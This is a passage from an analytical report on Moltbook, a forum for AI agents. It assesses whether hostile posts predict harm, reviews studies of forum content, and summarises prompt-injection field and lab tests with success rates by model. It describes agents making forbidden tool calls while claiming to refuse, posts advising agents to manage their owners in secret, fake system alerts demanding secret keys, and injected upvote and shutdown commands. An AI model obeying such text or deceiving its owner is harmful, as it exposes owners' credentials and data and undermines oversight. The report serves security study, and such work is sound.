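The argument about lasting intentions does not apply to every harmful act. Organising a strike for next month requires memory and persistence, but an agent could publish its owner's inbox in a few minutes. Alexander also expected the four-hour limit to weaken quickly, because time horizons were doubling about every five months, and newer models have gone well past it. A lasting intention can also come from the agent's prompt. Alexander suspected that some of the more persistent religions on Moltbook had survived because of a stable prompt, such as an instruction to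 keep working on the religion. A hostile purpose in SOUL.md would last in the same way until someone edited the file.

Both sides assume that what a model writes is some guide to what it does, which is also doubtful. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six frontier models simulated tools in settings such as a pharmaceutical company and tried to get them to make forbidden tool calls. All six sometimes made the forbidden call and then wrote a reply refusing the request. This happened 219 times even when the models were under standing instructions to check that each action was authorised. The experiment did not look for the opposite case, in which a model makes a threat and never carries it out, but it weakens any inference from words to actions, including the inference that an agent with friendly posts is safe.

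The most important question Alexander left open is whether the training that should stop chat models from carrying out harmful plans would also restrain these agents. As agents become more capable, they may reach the point where a plot could work and then drop it because of that training. But the role of a talking lobster on a forum for machines may be so unlike the conversations used in training that the restraint does not apply. He did not know which was true, and he could not find out from the posts alone.

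### The Sabbath test

Alexander's test is whether activity on the forum has effects outside it. Agents on Moltbook were founding religions. If one of these religions forbade tool calls on the Sabbath, would its members stop calling tools that day, even in their ordinary work? Would a programmer who had sent an agent to Moltbook for fun find his projects stalled once a week?

This would be fairly easy to check, because OpenClaw's session transcripts record tool calls. A researcher would have to allow for the owners' habits, since many owners probably ask their agents for less on a Saturday. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) notes that activity on the forum peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people often triggered the posts. A fair comparison would therefore use agents that run on the same model and do similar work but never joined the religion.

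If the converts did stop, it would show that something an agent picked up on a forum had carried over into its other sessions and overridden its owner's requests. That would be remarkable whether or not the agent believed anything. It would be weaker evidence about harm, because doing nothing requires no tool or skill. A closer test would use a hostile idea, such as the advice in some Moltbook posts that agents manage their owners in secret. A researcher could plant errors in the work of agents that had endorsed this advice and of agents that had not, then compare how many each group reported.

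A failed test is harder to interpret. The agent may have forgotten the religion, remembered it but not noticed that it was Saturday, or remembered the rule and noticed the day but put its owner's request first. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) separates keeping an intention, recognising the moment for it, and acting on it. Only a forgotten religion would mean that the talk had left no trace. The researcher could distinguish these cases by asking the agent, during its ordinary work, what its religion requires and what day it is.

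Alexander described another test, a strike that some agents had provisionally planned for 1 March. Agents would switch to open-source models for 24 hours instead of refusing to work. This is more demanding than keeping a Sabbath, because each striker would have to remember the date and change its own configuration. Alexander's verdict after the first weekend was that Moltbook was "not too real yet". He wrote that even a small strike would move him towards treating it as real, though he doubted that the agents could organise anything a month ahead.

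### Six conditions for harm by the author

A hostile post predicts harm by the agent that posted it only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The agent wrote the post.
2. The disposition expressed in the post carries over into the agent's other sessions.
3. The agent has the tool that the harmful act requires.
4. The agent acts without being asked.
5. The agent is competent enough to complete the act.
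6. Nobody stops it.

The first condition can fail because people can post on Moltbook without an agent. If the owner wrote the threat, the post is evidence about the owner and has little to do with what the agent will do unsupervised. The threat may still be worrying, especially as the owner can use everything the agent has access to.

Whether an agent keeps a disposition depends largely on its memory. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* says an agent's personality lasts "until its context changes". *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents over a month. It found that their posts matched their declared personas only weakly and that the match weakened as they interacted more, which suggests that most attitudes fade.

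Two features of OpenClaw can keep a hostile attitude from fading. The agent can write the attitude into its workspace files, and its heartbeat normally runs in the same session as the owner's conversation, so a hostile post from an hour ago may still be in the context window when the owner next asks for help. Alexander noticed that one agent, Eudaemon_0, had picked up a distinction from Islamic thought about sincerity and then mentioned it everywhere. He guessed that a messaging app was keeping another agent's words permanently in Eudaemon_0's prompt. The idea was harmless, but a hostile one could persist in the same way.

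Permissions directly change only whether an agent has a given tool. They may also affect its competence indirectly, since an agent with shell access can look up instructions or install a program it lacks. One agent reportedly set up its own telephone number this way.

The heartbeat lets an agent act without a message from its owner, though the agent normally uses it to work through the owner's checklist. Modern Descartes' *Agents with agency* lists this timed trigger next to the agent's power to edit its own system prompt. The combination is more worrying than either feature alone, because an agent that can rewrite its standing instructions can add an item for its next heartbeat, and by then the item looks like any other instruction.

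An owner who finds a threat from their agent can check the transcript for a scheduled job or a drafted email from around the same time, to see whether the threat went further than words. Tang and colleagues call a promise anchored if the agent calls a tool that would make it happen in the same turn, for example by creating the reminder it has just promised. When they gave four small models a scheduler, the models made no such call for 7.6 percent of the promises that needed it, not counting replies that mainly asked the user for more details. The models therefore matched promises with tool calls fairly reliably when a user had asked for something, though the researchers checked only that a call was present and not that its details were right. This result may not hold for threats on a forum.

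### An estimate with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how these conditions combine. Suppose 10,000 agent accounts each post a threat to publish their owner's private email, and we want to know how many will carry out the threat within a month.

Let the chance that the agent wrote the post be 0.3, the chance that the disposition carries over 0.05, and the chance that the agent acts on it unasked also 0.05. A last factor of 0.5 covers both competence and not being stopped. Tool access is the factor that permissions change. The chance for one agent is then:

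0.3 × 0.05 × tool access × 0.05 × 0.5

If one agent in ten has the necessary access, the chance is 0.0000375, or about 0.4 expected cases among the 10,000. If nine in ten have it, about 3.4 cases are expected. Broad permissions multiply the risk by nine, but it is still small because most of the hostile agents fail some other condition.

The table starts from the estimate of 3.4 and changes one factor at a time.

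| Factor | Invented value | Expected cases if the factor doubles | Expected cases if the factor is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote the post | 0.3 | 6.8 | 11.3 |
| The disposition carries over | 0.05 | 6.8 | 67.5 |
| The agent has the tool | 0.9 | Cannot double | 3.8 |
| The agent acts unasked | 0.05 | 6.8 | 67.5 |
| The agent is competent and nobody stops it | 0.5 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, but some factors can grow much more than others. Once nine in ten agents have the tool, giving it to the rest adds little. Persistence and unprompted action each start at 0.05, so raising either one could increase the result up to twentyfold. If better memory and more frequent heartbeats raised both to 0.2, the estimate would rise from 3.4 to 54. Even with tool access at only 0.1, it would be 6, which is more than the original estimate for agents with broad permissions.

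Safeguards reduce the last factor. An approval gate that cut it from 0.5 to 0.05 would reduce 3.4 cases to about 0.3, roughly the effect of withholding the tool from most agents. Cartagena and Teixeira found that models attempted forbidden calls just as often when software blocked those calls, so a gate probably would not make the agents try less often.

An agent's chance of acting unasked also builds up from many small chances. One with a 30-minute heartbeat wakes about 1,440 times in a month. A chance of about one in 28,000 each time it wakes is enough to give it a 0.05 chance of acting unasked at some point in the month. A researcher who watched such a hostile agent for a day would almost certainly not see it act unasked.

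### Where the estimate can mislead

Multiplying the factors is correct only if each one is calculated for agents that have already met the earlier conditions. For example, the chance of acting unasked has to be the chance among agents whose hostility has persisted, not among all agents. The estimate used general figures throughout, so it in effect treated the factors as independent.

Whether an agent carries a disposition over and whether it acts unasked are probably not independent. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 owners have written a hostile character into SOUL.md and told the agent to act on it at every heartbeat, while the other 9,500 agents never carry a disposition over and never act unasked. Both factors still average 0.05, but the same 500 agents now meet both conditions, so the expected number of cases is 67.5 instead of 3.4.

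The error can also go the other way. An owner who builds a villain for fun may also tend to run it on a spare machine with no accounts connected. If only one in ten of those 500 agents had access to the owner's email, the figure would fall from 67.5 to 7.5. Owners presumably include both kinds, and an average for all of them would hide the few who matter most.

The cases are not independent. *Welcome to Moltbook* notes that many of the agents were instances of the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. If hostility carries over into action in a random 5 percent of agents, a few cases might occur in most months. If there is instead a 5 percent chance that a flaw in the shared model makes it carry over in all of them, there are no cases 19 times out of 20 and about 67 at once the other time. The average is 3.4 either way, but an uneventful month is much less reassuring in the second situation.

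The estimate also lacks a comparison with agents that have never posted anything hostile, which sometimes leak email too, through mistakes or because someone has tricked them. If 10,000 friendly agents would also produce three or four cases a month, the hostile posts don't help us identify which agents to worry about, even if every post was sincere. A hostile post is a useful warning only if its author is more likely to cause harm than a friendly agent with the same tools.

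### When the post is an instruction

A hostile post can also cause harm through the agents that read it, and most of the six conditions are then unnecessary. The author needs no tools and doesn't have to remember writing the post. The reading agent doesn't have to be hostile. It only has to fetch the post, treat it as an instruction, have the tool the instruction requires, and not be stopped. The author can even make up for the reading agent's lack of skill by including the exact command to run.

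*When Agents Talk* concludes that its findings do not depend on how many of Moltbook's authors were human. It identifies posts that urged agents to run commands on their owners' computers, hand over credentials, send their traffic through a stranger's server or install untrusted skills. The paper says of the agents, "The risk is that they are designed to be trusting." The posts most likely to do harm this way need not sound hostile, since a command is easier to hide in a helpful tip about saving memory than in a call to end humanity.

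An agent named after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted attempted prompt injections meant to make other agents turn themselves off. Its owner said it started the campaign by itself after he told it to save the environment, but Alexander did not believe him. The author's motives mattered little, because any agent that obeyed the posts would have shut down whether or not the owner was telling the truth.

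As another invented example, suppose 10,000 agents read one post containing a harmful command. Nine in ten have shell access, one in a hundred of those follows the instruction, and something stops half of those that do. Then 45 agents would carry out the command, even if none of them is hostile. Broad permissions matter as much here as before, but the conditions hardest for a hostile author to meet, persistence and acting unasked, no longer apply, because the heartbeat brings the agent to the post. The most important figure is the share of agents that follow the instruction, which depends on the model and on how the attacker words the post. Agents that share a model tend to share its weaknesses, so wording that works on one may work on thousands.

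Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reports a related concern among security researchers, who thought attackers could use Moltbook to test prompt injections on hobbyists' agents, where hardly anyone was watching, and then use the successful ones against mainstream services.

If an agent has persistent memory, a hostile instruction can take effect later. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* quotes researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, who describe an attack split into fragments that each look harmless. The agent saves the fragments to its memory on different days, and they become a usable instruction only when it later reads them together. An owner or moderator who checked each post as it arrived would find nothing to remove, but an approval gate would still catch the final command if the owner had switched one on.

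A post can also influence other agents without giving an order. *MoltNet* found that hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in the replies, although agents that met hostility usually disengaged instead of escalating. To cause harm, each agent that a post provoked into writing angrily would still have to meet the same six conditions as the original author.

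## What the agents posted and who wrote it: studies of forum content

Moltbook's posts are public, and researchers can download them in bulk through the same interface that agents use to read them. Several teams did so within weeks of the launch. The share of posts they reported as harmful ranges from under 1 percent to more than a quarter, mainly because they counted different things. A flood of near-identical posts on 31 January, probably the work of one person, also distorts some of the figures.

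### Three counts of harmful posts

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, collected 44,411 posts from the forum's first days, all published before 1 February. They assigned almost all of them one of nine topics and one of five toxicity levels: safe, edgy, toxic, manipulative or malicious. Toxic posts contain insults, harassment or hate speech. Manipulative posts pressure the reader, for example through fear or demands for obedience, and malicious posts include scams, attempts to steal private data and instructions for abuse. Two researchers labelled a random sample of 381 posts by hand, and then GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, labelled the whole collection.

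The model's labels matched the researchers' on 91.9 percent of the sample. This is a weak check on the rarer labels, because a sample of that size would contain only about five malicious posts. A program that called every post safe would be right about toxicity 73 percent of the time. The two researchers also disagreed a good deal at first. On toxicity they scored 0.44 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and reached 0.75 only after rewriting their guidelines.

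*When Agents Talk* covers 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February. The researchers at 10a Labs had a language model sort posts into benign and harmful, then divide the harmful ones into toxic, manipulative and malicious. They reviewed about 400 labels by hand and disagreed with the model most often about manipulative posts. They warn that the model may have put too many posts in that category. A security specialist also reviewed the posts that the model had labelled malicious, so the figure for malicious posts is the most dependable of its kind.

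Zerhoudi and colleagues had the largest collection of posts and comments, dating from 27 January to 9 March. After filtering, they labelled 2,494,810 items on the same five-level scale as Jiang and colleagues.

| Study | Items labelled | Toxic | Manipulative | Malicious | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,376 posts | 10.4% | 6.7% | 1.4% | 18.6% |
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts | 3.7% | 12.9% | 1.5% | 18.3% |
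| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 2,494,810 posts and comments | 3.1% | 17.3% | 7.2% | 27.6% |

The first two totals are close, but their components are not. The total in *When Agents Talk* also includes a few harmful posts that received no second label. Jiang and colleagues report that about 27 percent of posts carried some risk, including edgy posts. The 27.6 percent reported by Zerhoudi and colleagues is similar, but it excludes a further 33 percent of items that they classed as edgy.

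The higher figure in the largest study may be due largely to its method. Zerhoudi and colleagues turned each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For each label, they found 20 typical points among posts that already had that label, then gave every new text the label of the nearest point. The 20 malicious points came from 633 posts, and the 20 safe points came from 32,399. Because the method doesn't account for how common each label is, it will tend to assign rare labels too often. Embeddings also group texts by subject, so a warning about stolen passwords may lie close to an attempt to steal them.

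GPT-5.2 produced all 44,376 starting labels for Jiang and colleagues, but Zerhoudi and colleagues describe them as the work of two human experts. Any mistakes in the labels carried over into their study.

The results for individual topics suggest that the method affected the findings. Jiang and colleagues classified 6.3 percent of posts about economics as malicious, and Zerhoudi and colleagues 48.5 percent. The share of political content classified as safe was 39.7 percent in the first study and 0.2 percent in the second. It is hard to believe that only about one political item in 450 was harmless, even though the forum changed between January and March and the later study included comments.

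### A slogan posted 5,000 times

In Jiang and colleagues' data, harmful posts peaked between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 31 January, when they made up two-thirds of about 7,500 posts. Busier hours generally had a higher share of harmful posts, and the researchers interpreted the peak as crowd behaviour, comparing the agents to people who lose their individual judgement in a crowd. They also noted that a popular post rejecting obedience to humans had appeared at 15:13, shortly before the surge.

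*When Agents Talk* reports that an account named Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts at 16:06, each offering to trade upvotes ("Karma for Karma") and ending with the words "No more humans". An account named thehackerman had already posted a version of the message 199 times at 15:49, and the 10a Labs team thinks one operator probably controlled both accounts. Moltbook's instructions allowed an agent one post every 30 minutes, but the site evidently did not enforce the limit.

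Jiang and colleagues noticed Hackerclaw's posts and described them as flooding, but evidently included them in their toxicity figures. Leaving out the hour of the flood reduces the harmful share of their collection from 18.6 to 8.8 percent, and the toxic share from 10.4 to 1.8 percent. The labels were also inconsistent. The model labeled only 3,987 posts from that hour as toxic, so it must have given several hundred near-identical posts some other label. The topic scheme included spam, but only 1,496 posts in the whole collection got that label, so most of the flood did not.

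The flood may not fully explain the link between busy hours and harmful posts, since hours with 1,000 to 5,000 posts averaged nearly 10 percent harmful posts. But the link is not good evidence that thousands of agents were making one another angrier.

### Rude, manipulative, fraudulent or hostile to people

The three harmful labels cover very different things, few of which resemble a threat to humanity. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the toxic level with a coarse post that mocks another agent for crowning itself king and begging for upvotes.

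Jiang and colleagues' example of a manipulative post invites agents to join a "Church of MEOWL" and promises that "holders" will be spared when Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, takes over. The post mentions a machine uprising but reads like an advertisement for a cryptocurrency. The definition of manipulative includes anti-human rhetoric, excessive flattery, fear appeals and demands for obedience, and neither their study nor the two later ones counts these separately.

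The popular post that appeared before the flood also mixed ideology with marketing. Titled "$SHIPYARD - We Did Not Come Here to Obey", it argued that agents should not be tools and called on them to organise, while promoting the cryptocurrency token $SHIPYARD.

Most malicious posts are attempts to get money, passwords or control of an agent. The largest group in *When Agents Talk* was a trading-signal scam from two accounts, and the next largest was a set of false predictions that civilisation would collapse, also from two accounts. Jiang and colleagues cite a fake system alert that orders agents to publish their secret keys within ten minutes or lose their connection. This report counts the alert as hostile because it urges agents to act against their owners, even though it expresses no hatred of people.

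Two other studies measured things that readers could easily mistake for hostility. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, used a word list to score 39,026 posts for language that prompts the reader to act, and found it in 18.4 percent. This figure is close to the 18.3 and 18.6 percent for harmful posts only by coincidence. Such a list can pick up harmless advice, such as how to connect a calendar, as well as harmful instructions to other agents. Manik and Wang found that risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that warned against them or appealed to norms.

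Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, used GPT-4o-mini to check 673,127 posts for political propaganda and found it in 1 percent. Two experts checked 800 posts and agreed with the model (a kappa of 0.64 to 0.71) about as well as they agreed with each other. Political propaganda is mostly about governments, wars and elections, so this figure is weak evidence of how agents regard people.

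### The share that was hostile to people

None of these studies isolates posts that are hostile in the sense used here. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Agents in the Wild*. They ran a keyword search on 137,485 posts from 28 January to 5 February and found 646 anti-human posts (0.47 percent) and 13,644 pro-human ones. They note that the anti-human posts were often satirical.

Keywords are a crude way to find hostility. A post that condemns calls to exterminate humanity may match the list, but advice to slow one's replies until the owner stops checking probably would not. Keywords also worked badly elsewhere in the same study. A search for cryptocurrency terms matched 55.5 percent of posts, partly because the terms included "molt", which is part of the forum's name. A broader set of words for safety topics matched 74 percent of posts in the sports group.

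The collection also seems to lack the Hackerclaw flood. The largest coordinated operation that Zhang and colleagues report is a message for creating cryptocurrency tokens, posted 2,411 times, and they would probably have noticed a slogan posted twice as often. They used an archive that collected posts by passive monitoring, which may not have captured 5,000 posts in one minute. Moltbook may also have deleted the posts before the archive could collect them.

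The share of hostile posts is much higher if the flood is included. *When Agents Talk* counts 5,295 posts with the slogan, or 2.3 percent of its collection. In the first days, Hackerclaw's posts alone made up about 10 percent of everything Jiang and colleagues downloaded. The share of hostile posts was therefore 0.5, 2.3 or 10 percent, depending on the dates and on whether thousands of copies of one sentence are counted separately. They should probably count as one post when the question is what agents might do.

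*When Agents Talk* provides another rough check. It sorted 4,943 heavily discussed posts into 98 groups by meaning, and one group, about human extinction and control of AI, had 20 posts, or 0.4 percent. Some of them may be sober discussions of AI risk, so presumably fewer than 20 favoured human extinction. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied a sentiment-recognition model to 122,438 posts and found that most were neutral in tone.

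Apart from floods, openly anti-human posts probably made up around half a percent of the total. Adding all the malicious posts would bring this to about 2 percent, but that assumes every scam urged agents to act against their owners. The true figure might still be higher, because quiet advice on deceiving an owner would count as manipulative, and no study has separated it from other manipulative posts.

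### Why upvotes do not measure support

Reports of the hostile posts often mentioned their thousands of upvotes, which made it seem that many agents agreed. According to Zhang and colleagues, the post with the highest score, "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 points, or about 27 for each of the 27,269 agents in their collection. Other registered accounts could vote without ever posting, but one person could register many accounts.

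Voters could also cheat. An agent named CircuitDreamer published "The Scoreboard is Fake", which described a flaw in the voting system and included a program to exploit it by sending 50 votes at once. In the hours after the slogan flood, Hackerclaw and thehackerman published 1,884 friendly greetings containing text disguised as system instructions, with commands for other agents to upvote and follow. One author announced that their post would reach the top of the forum, and apologised for tricking the agents that had upvoted it.

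Sources could also give different scores for the same post. LBC reported that "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE" had tens of thousands of upvotes, but Zhang and colleagues' data show a score of 190 and 2,966 comments. Moltbook may have removed false votes in between, or the two sources may have recorded the post at different times.

This matters for one of the more alarming results in *Agents in the Wild*, that posts its detector classed as attacks averaged 309 points, against 51 for normal posts. The four highest-scoring posts all count as attacks and together have nearly 2.8 million points. The detector found 15,915 attacks among posts and comments combined, so attack posts received at most about 4.9 million points, and those four hold more than half. If the votes on those four were false, much of the apparent preference for attacks disappears.

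Downvotes are also a poor guide to disapproval. Jiang and colleagues found that seven of the ten most upvoted posts were also among the ten most downvoted. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the ten accounts with the most harmful posts and comments had received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

### A few accounts wrote much of it

Those ten accounts, out of more than 30,000 authors, produced 20.5 percent of the harmful items that Zerhoudi and colleagues counted. The most prolific repeated nearly the same text, which looks like spam. Six others had almost identical profiles, with 63 to 66 percent of their output labelled harmful and a similar tendency to stray from the topic of the post they were answering. They may have had one owner or shared a set of instructions, but the study does not establish this.

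Political propaganda was also concentrated in a few accounts. Of the 93,714 agents that Jose and colleagues studied, 1,402 posted any, and 50 of those wrote about half of it. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts, numbered names or activity at the same times, in 13.7 percent of agents. One family of accounts had 141 numbered variants. These signs can also appear without coordination, since agents with the same model and instructions may well write similar things at similar times.

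So the number of hostile posts is a poor guide to how many hostile agents there were, and a worse guide to how many owners they had.

### The exposed database

In the forum's first week, anyone who copied an agent's access token could post as that agent. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the company found a misconfigured database that gave full access to all of the site's data, including 1.5 million of the agents' tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. The technology news site 404 Media also reported that the database let anyone take control of any agent on the site.

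According to Fortune (2026), outsiders could read or change the data without logging in, and Wiz's researchers confirmed that they could edit live posts. Someone could therefore have changed an agent's published post from friendly to threatening, and readers would still have seen the agent's name above it. Some of the private messages also contained complete credentials for other services, such as keys for OpenAI's models.

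Wiz showed that posts could be forged, but did not show that anyone had forged a particular post. None of the studies reports tracing a hostile post to a stolen token. Still, an account name is weak evidence of who wrote a post in those first days, when the most famous posts appeared. Jiang and colleagues' whole collection comes from that period.

Most impostors did not need the database, because anyone could register an account and send posts from their own program. Wiz counted about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 accounts each. One of the ten most downvoted posts that Jiang and colleagues found was by someone who claimed to be a human who had hacked into the site, which is also impossible to check.

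### Telling people from timers

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), the study in which Li concluded that people were behind most of the viral posts, tries to separate human influence from automatic activity by timing. An agent that runs on a heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts an agent does so in bursts. The study measures this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap:

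coefficient of variation = standard deviation of gaps ÷ mean gap

If an agent posts after gaps of 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes, the coefficient of variation is about 0.02. If the gaps are 2, 3, 5 and 590 minutes, because its owner used it for a while and then went to bed, the coefficient is about 1.7. The study treats values below 0.5 as a sign of automatic scheduling.

Timing is a useful clue, and a person is less likely to match an agent's timing by accident than its writing style. But it can mislead in both directions. A person can write posts in advance and have a simple program publish them every half hour. An agent can also post irregularly without its owner's involvement, for example if its computer goes to sleep.

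A change in Moltbook's instructions created another source of error. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the instruction files and found that the recommended interval between visits fell from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted exactly on schedule for two days before the change and two days after it would have gaps with a coefficient of about 1.2, and would look like a person unless the researcher analysed the two periods separately.

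A regular posting schedule also does not show where an agent's opinions came from. An owner could write a few lines of hatred for humanity into SOUL.md and never intervene again. The timing would correctly identify the posts as automatic, but the hostility would have come from the owner.

### Owners' files and Moltbook's instructions

According to *When Agents Talk*, some owners probably specify their agent's beliefs, tone and posting rules in detail in its persona files, while others leave most of this to the model. Outsiders usually cannot tell which from a post, because the files are on the owners' machines. Some have become public, such as the persona file of the agent MJ Rathbun, but the studies of forum content had none for the accounts they counted.

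Moltbook's own instructions also strongly affected how active agents were. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files for agents, identified six changes and compared activity before and after each. After the site introduced limits for new agents, the number of actions they took on their first day fell by 88 percent. Around 1 March the site updated its heartbeat file to tell agents not to post merely because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48 percent.

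Gentler advice had less effect. The instructions had long encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but agents rarely did. Upvotes on comments rose only slightly after upvoting became an explicit step in the checklist. These comparisons have no control group, and the last one covers only four days, so other events could explain part of the changes. Still, the drop in posting after one sentence of advice suggests that many agents posted because a checklist had told them to. If so, posting is weak evidence of what an agent wanted.

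The content of the posts was more stable. Through all six revisions, the agents kept the same flattering tone, used much the same vocabulary in every group and presented similar identities. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the underlying models. Owners' descriptions of their agents also seem to have had limited influence, since 97.9 percent of agents never posted in a group that matched their profile. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every example in Moltbook's instructions used the general group, which received 63 percent of all posts. An agent's public profile may also differ from the persona file it follows.

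### Reading a hostile post as a sign

A threat on Moltbook could therefore have come from several sources. The agent's owner may have typed it, asked for something provocative or written a villain's persona for the agent months earlier. The model may have produced it in reply to another agent, or a spammer may have posted it to get upvotes. In the first week, a stranger could also have posted it from the agent's account.

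A post that a person forged or typed does not bear on how the agent behaves elsewhere. But if the owner wrote a hostile persona file, that human authorship makes the post a better warning about the agent, because the file also applies when the agent answers the owner's email.

The owner can usually tell these cases apart by looking at the persona file and the session transcript, but researchers who download the forum cannot. Jose and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their results as patterns on Moltbook, not as clean evidence about independent agents. The same caution applies to the claim that anti-human posts were rare. If people also wrote many of the friendly posts, the ratio of 21 pro-human posts to each anti-human one does not reliably show how friendly the agents were, just as the manifestos do not reliably show how hostile they were.

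### What the same agents did elsewhere

Forum archives contain posts, comments and votes, but not the agents' other tool calls. This is a larger problem than mislabelled posts or uncertain authorship, and it would remain even if both were solved. In an archive, an agent that posted a manifesto and then deleted its owner's files would look the same as one that posted the same manifesto and then sorted its owner's calendar.

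*When Agents Talk* did not attempt to measure whether the malicious posts compromised anyone's computer or changed any agent's behaviour. Manik and Wang leave the study of tool-use records to future research. Zhang and colleagues classified 4.9 percent of the replies to attack posts as compliant, but an agent that agreed to an instruction may have done nothing further, and others may have carried out instructions without replying.

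Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted 12,470 different Ethereum addresses, which identify accounts on a public cryptocurrency ledger, from forum text and found that 3,529 of them had made or received payments. Many of the addresses were therefore real, but this doesn't show that agents had moved the money. In several of the cases they sampled, the payments took place well before the posts. They also tested leaked keys and passwords where they could and found none that worked, though some were several days old and their owners might have cancelled them.

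The same study found a few posts that appear to record actions. The researchers grouped 587 entries about computer attacks by similarity. One group was 15 posts with the same failed command for searching a website's hidden pages, each with the error message caused by omitting a required option. Other posts showed attack commands with their supposed output, as if the author were reporting live. A model can invent output, but the same error in 15 posts is an odd thing to make up, so a person or program probably ran the command.

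Eight other posts combined instructions for attacking particular internet addresses with a political justification for breaking the law. Of the posts in the forum data, these probably come closest to combining hostile intent with technical action. The study did not establish whether an agent or a person wrote them, or whether any attack succeeded.

None of these studies had access to the session transcripts on the owners' computers, which could show whether hostile posters behave differently. The closest evidence connecting forum text to action outside the forum comes from the security company Zenity Labs, which placed links in Moltbook posts and recorded the requests that arrived when agents followed them. The requests show what agents did after reading a post, but not what the agents that wrote hostile posts did.

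## Whether outside text becomes action: controlled attack tests

Whether a post works as an instruction depends largely on how readily the agents that read it obey text from strangers. Several research groups have tested this since February 2026, mostly by attacking OpenClaw agents they had set up themselves. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Only one group ran its test on Moltbook.

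### A field test on Moltbook

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how the company's researchers got agents to open links on the forum. They wrote posts that linked to a harmless page on their own server, which recorded each visitor's network address. Their first post, written by hand and styled as a prompt injection, received five upvotes, several comments and the first visits to the page. When they tried to post it again, Moltbook suspended the account for duplicate content, and a reworded version got no upvotes or comments. Cryptocurrency spam also filled the main group, so a new post stayed in view for only five to ten minutes.

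The team then moved its experiments off the site. It saved a copy of the feed, replaced one post with a test version, and had its own agents read the copy. These agents ran on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus models. They largely ignored simple prompt injections, and they skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam. Posts that resembled ordinary forum discussion did better. The team then published many variations of these posts on Moltbook from several accounts and used its accounts to upvote them. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from Zenity.

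In less than a week the server recorded more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries. Zenity counts each address as one agent that read a post and decided to follow its link. This count is unreliable because several agents on one computer share an address, a home connection may change its address and be counted twice, and curious people and programs that copy the forum can also open links. Zenity says that it recorded only agents but doesn't explain how it recognised them.

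Even so, the visits are good evidence that text on Moltbook caused programs on hundreds of computers to contact a server chosen by the text's author. They do not show what share of agents responded, because nobody knows how many saw the posts. They also do not show that the same agents would have run a harmful command. Opening a link is a normal part of reading a forum, and an owner who had sent an agent to Moltbook would probably not have minded. Reading the linked page is more dangerous, because its text also enters the agent's context window and can contain instructions that Moltbook's moderators never see. Zenity Labs argues that it could have delivered far more harmful instructions in this way. It probably could have, but the agents in its own laboratory mostly ignored plain instructions of that kind.

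The ethics are debatable. The researchers did no evident damage, and they could not have learned in a laboratory how real owners had configured their agents. But they deceived agents whose owners had not agreed to take part, got around the site's one-agent-per-person model, manipulated votes and put the visitors' approximate locations on a public map. They mention no ethics review.

### Web posts, emails and group chats

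In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested whether agents obey harmful instructions. They installed OpenClaw on a rented server and connected it to test accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Gmail, and to a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. They then planted 169 instructions where the agent would come across them. Each had one of five goals: to send out wallet secrets, forward a summary of private emails, transfer cryptocurrency, switch off the firewall or run a stranger's program. The table shows the share of instructions each model carried out.

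| Location of the instruction | Attempts per model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| File on the agent's computer | 50 | 0% | 34% | 30% | 12% | 50% |
| Public code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web post | 50 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
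| All | 169 | 10.7% | 27.2% | 29.6% | 16.6% | 27.8% |

The group-chat result occurred because OpenClaw passed messages from group members to the model under the same label as messages from the user, whereas it labelled web pages and emails as tool output. The attack worked even from an account that had never paired with the agent, so the pairing codes that stopped strangers from sending it direct messages gave no protection in a group chat.

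An agent reads Moltbook by running a command, so a forum post reaches the model as tool output and most resembles the public web post in this test. Four of the five models obeyed none of the 50 web posts. This is reassuring, but 50 attempts can easily miss a low rate of obedience. A model that obeyed one post in a hundred would obey none of the 50 about 60 percent of the time. On a forum with thousands of agents, that rate would still mean many harmful commands.

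The same 50 combinations of wording and goal succeeded much more often when placed in a file on the agent's own computer. The success rate rose from 0 to 50 percent for GLM-5 and from 0 to 34 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some models may be more likely to act on text simply because it is on their owner's disk, but the file was also a to-do list, where tasks are expected. Either way, the difference matters for agents that copy what they read into files.

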